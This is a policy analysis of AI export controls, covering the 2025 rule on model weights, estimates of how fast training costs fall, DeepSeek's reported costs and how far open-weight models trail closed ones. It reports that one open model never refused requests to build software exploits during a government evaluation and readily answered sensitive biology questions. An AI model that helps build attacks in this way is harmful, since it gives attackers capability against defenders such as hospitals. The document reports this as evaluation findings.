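A company or trade association can submit evidence that a controlled item is available from foreign suppliers, and the Commerce Department then investigates. If the department finds that it is, the item is normally decontrolled, but the President can keep the control on national security grounds while diplomats try to persuade the foreign supplier's government to adopt it too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced the 1979 Act as the main legal basis for these controls, still directs the department to have a process for comparing the quality and quantity of foreign items. It also states that controls imposed by only one country on widely available items are generally less effective.

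Findings of foreign availability are rare. In February 2015, the department announced that China could get a type of plasma etching machine, used in making chips, from a non-American source. The big relaxations of controls bypassed the procedure. GAO pointed out that the President did not have to analyse foreign availability before raising the computer thresholds, and GAO's own analysis did not find it. For encryption, President Clinton's executive order of November 1996 declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, which removed encryption from the procedure altogether.

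The record suggests that the legal test is a poor predictor of whether officials will keep a control. The quantity condition is also hard to meet for physical goods. An excellent Chinese AI chip would not meet it if the factory could make only a few thousand. Quantity hardly matters for published model weights, because everyone who wants the file can copy it.

### The 2025 control on model weights

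In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to build that last point into a control from the start. Its AI Diffusion Rule created the first export control on AI models, listed under the classification code ECCN 4E091. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting further training after the initial run. Exporting those weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for companies from the United States and 17 close partners, and refusal for everyone else.

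The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States, if the data centre used chips under US jurisdiction. BIS (2025) also required approved foreign data centres holding such weights to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection, so that nobody could slowly copy the weights out. The rule still expressly permitted customers abroad to use the models as a service.

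The rule exempted published weights because US export regulations do not cover published technology, so a developer could release a model to the whole world without asking permission. Closed models built on a published one were also exempt if the extra training used less than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher.

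The other exemption raised the licensing threshold automatically as more advanced models were published. The rule did not control any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. A license requirement fixed at 10^26 operations would have become pointless once a stronger model was free to download.

Suppose the most advanced published model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the 10^26 line and so doesn't affect the controls. Three American companies hold closed models trained with 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10^26 operations. All three need licences to send their weights to Brazil, for example, and BIS would refuse them by default. Then a company, which could be in any country, publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations.

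| Closed model | Training operations | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The effective threshold rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations on the day of the release, without any official decision. The limit on further training rises too, from 2.5 × 10^25 operations to 10^26, a quarter of the new model's total. A company could then train the published model with another 8 × 10^25 operations, keep the result closed and export it freely, which the old limit would not have allowed.

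In the terms of the Stanford study, this clause sets a lower bound that updates itself. Goodman and colleagues had complained that the government put off reviewing its computer thresholds until industry pressure became unbearable, and had asked for a review at least once a year. The clause avoided that delay. But it used the number of training operations as a proxy for ability, which also depends on how well a model is trained. Model A might have been trained with much better methods than the published model and be considerably more useful to an attacker, and the rule would still have freed it. An open model that wasted its compute would have freed as many closed models as a well-trained one that used the same amount.

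A company also has to know how much compute went into somebody else's model, which the developer may never have disclosed. ArentFox Schiff notes that companies could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it, and it expected the process to be difficult.

The clause also had no upper bound. Whether a model was exempt from control depended only on what others had published, not on whether it could do something dangerous that the published models could not. This fits the approach Goodman and colleagues described as controlling whatever can be controlled. That approach would suit a government trying to preserve a general lead, but it offers little to one worried about a specific ability, such as help with making a pathogen.

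BIS never enforced export control 4E091, so nobody found out how it would work. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, it issued an order to that one company. The National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed 4E091.

### How far the comparison holds

People often cite the history of export controls on computers and encryption as a warning against trying to control AI, and part of that warning applies. By several of the Stanford study's factors, AI chips look harder to control than old supercomputers. They are small, Nvidia sells very large numbers of them, and other companies build them into servers and resell them. Goodman and colleagues worried most about a move from special machines to standard parts that anyone can combine. That move has already happened in AI, where the biggest training clusters consist of many copies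 of one commercial product.

But in the 1990s, supercomputers used the same processors as workstations and personal computers, so governments could not withhold processors for one without withholding them for the others. Today's most powerful AI chips are data-centre products from a few suppliers, and a government can act on those suppliers even if it loses track of some chips afterwards. Lower-grade chips can't easily make up the difference for large training runs, for the same reason that clusters of workstations were bad at weather prediction. Clusters improved a lot after 1995, however, so engineers can narrow this gap.

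The upper bound may also behave differently for AI chips. The list of important applications for computers was fairly stable, and ordinary machines became powerful enough to run them. Training a frontier model takes more compute each year, and as long as that continues, there is a new application above the lower bound. A control meant to deny a rival the means to train frontier models could therefore keep a workable range for much longer than the computer controls did, though a control aimed at one fixed ability would not benefit from this growth.

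Published weights look more like encryption, since they are easy to copy and foreign developers supply them too. The strongest objection to treating the two alike is that a few organisations could cut off the supply of new frontier-level weights. The mathematics of strong encryption was in textbooks, and a few competent programmers anywhere could turn it into a product, so no company or government could have stopped the supply. Training a frontier-level model takes an expensive cluster, and only a few organisations can afford to train one and then give it away. If they chose to stop publishing, the best open model would stop improving and the lower bound it sets would stay where it was.

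The US government has some influence over whether American developers publish their models, but very little over whether Chinese developers do. The clause in 4E091 treated releases from both the same way, which was realistic because a model is equally available whoever releases it. It also meant that one foreign company could loosen an American control by releasing a model.

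## The falling cost of training a model of given ability

Toner's case against permanent nonproliferation rests on the falling cost of training a model with a given ability. Training a program to correctly label 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Language models have also become cheaper to train. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

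### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions in a row. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, and the developer turns those operations into a model with performance *p*:

- b = H(i), where H is *hardware price-performance*, which determines how many operations the money buys
- p = A(b), where A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which determines how much performance the operations yield

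Substituting one function into the other gives p = A(H(i)), so the effect of money on performance depends on both functions. Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. The practical abilities that come with better performance are harder to forecast and may appear abruptly.

The computing performance a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better training methods also halved the operations needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

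These improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford to reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys a better model than it did the year before, which they call the *performance effect*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ability costs $1 billion to reach today and that the cost falls tenfold each year. A laboratory that spends $100 million on each model can reach it after one year, a company that spends $10 million after two, and a university group that spends $1 million after three. After three years, the laboratory's $100 million buys training that would have cost $100 billion at the start. All three can then reach the original ability, but the laboratory's effective spending is still ten times the company's and 100 times the university group's.

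So the access effect alone is enough to defeat permanent nonproliferation, but the goal of staying first can still be achievable. The real gap is probably wider than in the example, because big developers increase their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that these developers doubled their spending on training about every two years. Developers also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

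The lead matters only as long as better performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spent a hundred times as much on the problem now would gain almost nothing. Once the leader reaches this *performance ceiling*, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect keeps helping others catch up. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice control that has to recognise twenty commands does not improve when its model learns rare words.

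Whether the benefit of a better model has a ceiling depends on the use. It does for Toner's fixed-capability targets, such as help with making a known pathogen. In a contest such as automated trading, even a small advantage over an opponent can bring a large reward, so the leader keeps gaining from a better model. Military competition probably works more like trading. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader could use its better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

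Some dangerous models may take little computing power to train even when they are first developed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Many laboratories could train a similar tool for designing pathogens, and controls on large quantities of chips would do little to stop them.

### How fast the cost falls

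The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, according to published estimates. The estimates differ mostly because they hold different things fixed.

The most cited figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection called Penn Treebank. They fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow, and each unit of size and data counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly five to 14 months), a fall of a little under 3-fold a year. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict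 text. It leaves out *post-training*, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem, which have produced many recent gains.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held ability on a broad range of tests fixed instead. No single test is hard enough to distinguish today's best models and easy enough to distinguish those of 2022, so they combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They then assumed that

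ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is how good the developer's methods are. To find k they needed models that shared the same methods and differed only in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models fitted, and gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A rise in b lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. But k comes from only 12 models, and the generations disagree. The first two imply 4-fold or 5-fold a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. With the statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

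The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Scher took a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then drew a line through them. He repeated this for different scores, and the median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. His best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

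| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Models covered | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting standard texts | 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | One ability score combined from 38 benchmarks | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | A score on the Artificial Analysis index | 2023–2025, including distilled models | 16-fold to 60-fold |

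Scher argues that his number, unlike the others, measures *catch-up* progress, the rate at which later developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already shown. Followers know that the ability is possible, and they can train on the outputs of stronger models. This distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small early language model cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of the larger model's training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to know how much ability a training run's own compute produces, but a government worried about terrorists or a rival state catching up has no reason to leave them out.

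Catch-up is therefore the right quantity for judging most denial, but Scher's measurement of it is shaky. His rates for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The fastest starts from Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its score about a week later with far less compute, according to Scher's data. Training methods did not improve that much in a week, so xAI had more likely used its compute inefficiently.

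Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper with Ho, raised this objection in the comments on Scher's post. He thought the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely seen as having made up for weak methods with enormous compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this. He still thought the method overstated catch-up, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because newer models do more computing when they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to inference. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up.

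Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 65 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Scher predicted that a year later someone would have reached 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. The median of 16 seems much safer to use than 60.

Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, gives a guess of 10-fold a year after counting post-training, with a range of 2 to 50. It also reports an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill. Part of the earlier work falsely assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected.

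The rate may also depend on how much compute the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design they replaced. At 10^15 operations, a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result. At 3 × 10^16, it needed about one twenty-sixth. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, but this is a very long extrapolation because the largest experiments used only 10^18. If the pattern holds, a group with a few graphics cards gains much less from new methods than a company with a large cluster does, and an average rate overstates the group's prospects.

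Large developers also tend to find the big improvements first. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A small developer can save money with such a method, but usually only after someone else has paid to discover it and let it become known.

### How long a follower has to wait

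These rates can be turned into waiting times. Call the cost of the first model with some ability C, and the factor by which that cost falls each year g. After t years the same ability costs C/g^t. A follower with a budget of B can afford it when the cost has fallen to B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a model cost $500 million to train, a follower with $5 million must wait for the cost of matching it to fall 100-fold. If the cost falls 3-fold a year, that takes ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years.

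This calculation assumes a constant price per operation, but hardware has also been getting cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys about 1.41 times as much computing each year, so g is multiplied by 1.41. A 3-fold yearly fall in cost becomes a 4.2-fold fall, and the wait shortens to 3.2 years. The table gives the wait in years for a $500 million model at several budgets.

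| Yearly fall in compute | Budget of $50 million | Budget of $5 million | $5 million, with cheaper hardware | Budget of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Estimates of how fast training costs fall each year differ 20-fold, but the resulting estimates of a follower's wait differ less than 4-fold because the formula uses logarithms. For the same reason, if one follower has a hundredth of the leader's budget, a second follower with a hundredth of the first's budget waits only twice as long. For defence planning, the wait for a company with $5 million is roughly one to four years. It is probably closer to four if the company is not very good at training models, because Scher's rate describes the most efficient developer in the world at the time, and most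 would-be followers are much less efficient.

The hardware column assumes that the follower can buy each new generation of chips at the market price, which export controls are meant to prevent. A Chinese company limited to older chips would get the savings from better methods but less of the savings from better hardware. This would delay it by up to a year if better methods cut the cost of training 3-fold a year, and by only a few weeks if they cut it 60-fold. The faster methods improve, the less chip controls can delay a follower in matching an ability that already exists.

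The last column, the relevant one for a criminal group, is less reassuring than it looks because the group doesn't have to train a model if somebody else publishes one. If training costs fall 16-fold a year, a developer with $50 million can match the model after about ten months. If that developer releases the weights, the group gets the ability two and a half years before it could have afforded to train the model itself. Nonproliferation therefore depends far more on how soon well-funded developers catch up and publish than on what the group can spend.

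Each of these waits is for a fixed model, but the leaders keep training better ones. If they double their spending every two years while the follower's budget stays at $5 million, and the cost of reaching a given ability falls 6-fold a year, the wait for the newest model grows by about ten weeks each year. This combines the performance effect with growing investment.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

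The cost of catching up became a political question in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which it released a month earlier with a stated training cost that looked very small next to American budgets. After R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the computing time by stage. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 chip-hours, or a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

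Nobody outside DeepSeek can verify the number of hours, but it is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates, from the model's size and the amount of training text, that training should have needed about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5 million GPU hours. This also means that DeepSeek's training followed the known relation between size and compute. DeepSeek made the model cheaper mostly by using only a small part of it for each token, a design known as mixture of experts.

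DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs to test designs, methods and data. It is also a rental price, so it is a poor guide to what a company must spend to own a cluster and pay researchers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for four large models including GPT-4, hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of development cost and research staff 29 to 49 percent, according to Huxiu's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026).

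Much of the argument was about what to compare the figure with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 30.84 million hours on the better H100 and performed about as well or worse. That makes V3 look eleven times more efficient. But Shah had singled out Llama 3.1 405B as one of two inefficiently trained models, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage.

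In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that it was still better than DeepSeek's V3 on many tests. He estimated that training costs normally fall about 4-fold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models by an amount worth another factor of two in compute. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models, and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". If a few tens of millions means $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth as much as Sonnet, which is consistent with his conclusion.

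Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls, and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. But a comparison with GPT-4, which doesn't depend on his account, gives a similar result. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and reportedly cost up to $100 million. Going from $100 million to V3's $5.6 million in that time means costs fell about 5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. V3 was the better model, so the cost of equal ability fell somewhat faster. That rate is near the middle of the published estimates and far slower than the collapse in costs that investors seemed to fear.

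R1 is less informative about cost. DeepSeek made it by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, in which the model practises problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Amodei thought this stage had probably been very cheap, because this kind of training was new and the first million dollars spent on it brought huge gains. He expected the advantage to disappear once everyone was spending heavily on it.

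People drew opposite lessons for export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had not been especially short of chips. According to press reports he could not confirm, it had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, including the weaker versions made for China, worth about $1 billion. That was perhaps a third to a half of what a major American developer had. He also argued that cheaper training makes companies want more chips, since they spend the savings on a better model. In his view, the controls were never going to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but were meant to stop it from getting the millions he expected the most powerful AI to need.

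Amodei has the better argument on this point, and DeepSeek's chief executive had named bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money, as the company's problem. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train a model close to the level the leaders had reached 7 to 10 months earlier. This was a failure for anyone hoping to keep that level of ability out of China altogether. It is much weaker evidence against denying compute, because DeepSeek would presumably have trained a better model with more chips.

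### Training costs disclosed since DeepSeek

Since V3 a few other developers of open-weight models have reported what training cost, and the numbers have become harder to compare. Some are hardly numbers at all. In late 2025 CNBC reported from an unnamed source that Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cost $4.6 million, and a member of the Moonshot team then said that this wasn't "an official number", according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Are DeepSeek Moments Now the New Normal?*

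*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, objects to giving a single dollar figure for training cost. Its 32-billion-weight model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip hour. The report emphasizes the work done outside the main run, especially in post-training, where theory offers little guidance and developers have to try several settings. To tune one step, the team tested four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

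A disclosure from 2026 shows the shift towards post-training more clearly. In September Luo Fuli, who leads the team behind the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi's MiMo models, publicly streamed the training page for MiMo-V2.6 while the models were training. The Standard's *Xiaomi's AI models training cost over HK$240,000 per hour* reports that the Pro and Flash versions together were costing up to $31,000 an hour and had passed $1.35 million, which is less than two days' spending at that rate. Huxiu explains that these were reinforcement-learning runs, so the figure leaves out pre-training. DeepSeek's whole post-training stage for V3 had cost about $10,000.

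A published pre-training cost therefore covers less of the real cost than it did in 2024. Catch-up estimates have the same weakness. Scher's compute data mostly leave out post-training, which he assumed took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of his models. If post-training has grown as much elsewhere as Xiaomi's bill suggests, a follower in 2026 will need more compute than his trend implies, unless distillation also greatly reduces the compute needed for post-training.

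Keeping up with the frontier costs much more than completing one training run. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu, more than 50 times DeepSeek's headline figure for V3. A company or state that wants to keep up can't avoid most of that spending, but one that only wants to reproduce an old ability can, because others have already done the research.

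Small groups now report training whole models for sums that a university department could raise. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a cost of about €500,000 for 250,000 GPU hours and 5.7 × 10^22 operations. This was around a fiftieth of the computation estimated for V3 at roughly a tenth of the cost, so each operation cost four or five times as much. Part of the reason is that the EngGPT2 team used older A100 chips and got only about 21 percent of their rated speed. The simple formula does not account for less practiced developers getting less computation for their money.

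*Puro-2B* (2026) reports a much lower cost. It describes training a model on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards for less than $5,090, with results comparable to Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Training took about 22,500 card-hours, or around four months on eight cards. Export licensing and data-centre inspections are unlikely to stop training on this scale, but a model this small is far less capable than any that worries advocates of nonproliferation.

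## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How long a group must wait to download a capable model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Measurements from 2026 put the lag at about two to ten months. They differ because researchers test different abilities and disagree about when an open model counts as having caught up.

### Points and months

Researchers measure the gap in points or in months. The gap in points is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score on the same day. The gap in months is how long before that day a closed model first reached the open model's score.

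Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35, or 7.75 points higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.45 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

Gaps in points are hard to compare between tests, and they mean little when a test is too easy. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave several models 30 competition mathematics problems. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5, although the two were far apart on harder tests. Months are the same unit on every test, but a lag in months can be measured only for levels that open models have already reached. *How far behind are open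 models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, calls this the backward-looking gap. A government planning its defences would prefer to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that until they have matched it.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and by 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (0 to 14). Its next analysis found a gap of four months and 8 points (7 to 11) for January to May 2026.

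A four-month lag and an 8-point gap seem inconsistent. Epoch has estimated that the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take six to seven months. Epoch illustrates an 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results in which some results repeat and others are left out. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. The October analysis was similarly lenient and counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the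 higher score, the average lag in 2026 rose from four months to six, which is close to what the 8 points imply.

Closed models have been clearly better for about four months and probably better for about six. The six-month figure is closer to the usual meaning of lag. The lenient rule also favors models with few benchmark results, because their scores are more uncertain and they can more easily count as equal to a stronger model.

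The increase from 3.5 to four months is weak evidence that the gap grew. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and Epoch changed its method, averaging over score levels the first time and over days the second. The gap has also closed at times. By Epoch's rating, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

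The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). It uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same tests over time, and counts each lag from the day a closed model became publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because its score matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

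The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. An average over all days, like Epoch's for 2026, will therefore be higher than an average over release days, even when the data are the same. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

### Cyber ability

Governments have measured the gap most carefully in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test.

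One test used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or working out what a program does from its compiled code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight normally needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

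The other kind was a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

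AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. A skilled person could do the planning and use the model for the individual steps, so the shorter lag probably applies to skilled groups. Someone who needs the model to do everything would have to wait longer. The simulated networks also have no defenders, so neither figure measures how the models would do against a well-protected company.

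From the narrow tasks and the ranges together, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. AISI warned that the smaller gap does not show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest it had seen.

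CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used other tests and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. A model about four months behind can therefore score less than half as high as the leader if the leaders have just improved quickly.

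Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In Z.ai's own results, it narrowly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws in software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combined several cyber benchmarks in October 2026 and placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch did not develop any of these models, so its estimate is a better guide than Z.ai's result on finding flaws.

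AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models. CAISI called the comparison preliminary because Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, and 41 tasks leave a wide margin of error.

Open models also come with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that open models help defenders more than attackers because a system that stops one attack can stop millions. It also quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who calls this overstated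 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

### Other abilities

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In the spring of 2026, it had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's results put it closer to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

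The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and as an agency of the US Commerce Department, CAISI does have some reason to like the result. But two of its nine tests used questions kept private by CAISI or an outside organisation, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on them. For its later test of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model's weights and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's earlier evaluations, of DeepSeek's models and of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, also put the Chinese models behind the best American ones.

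Epoch measured visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The data may also be thin. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* wrote that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when a version of Kimi K2 managed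 58-minute tasks. That was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already more than eight months old.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | Varies | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
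| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
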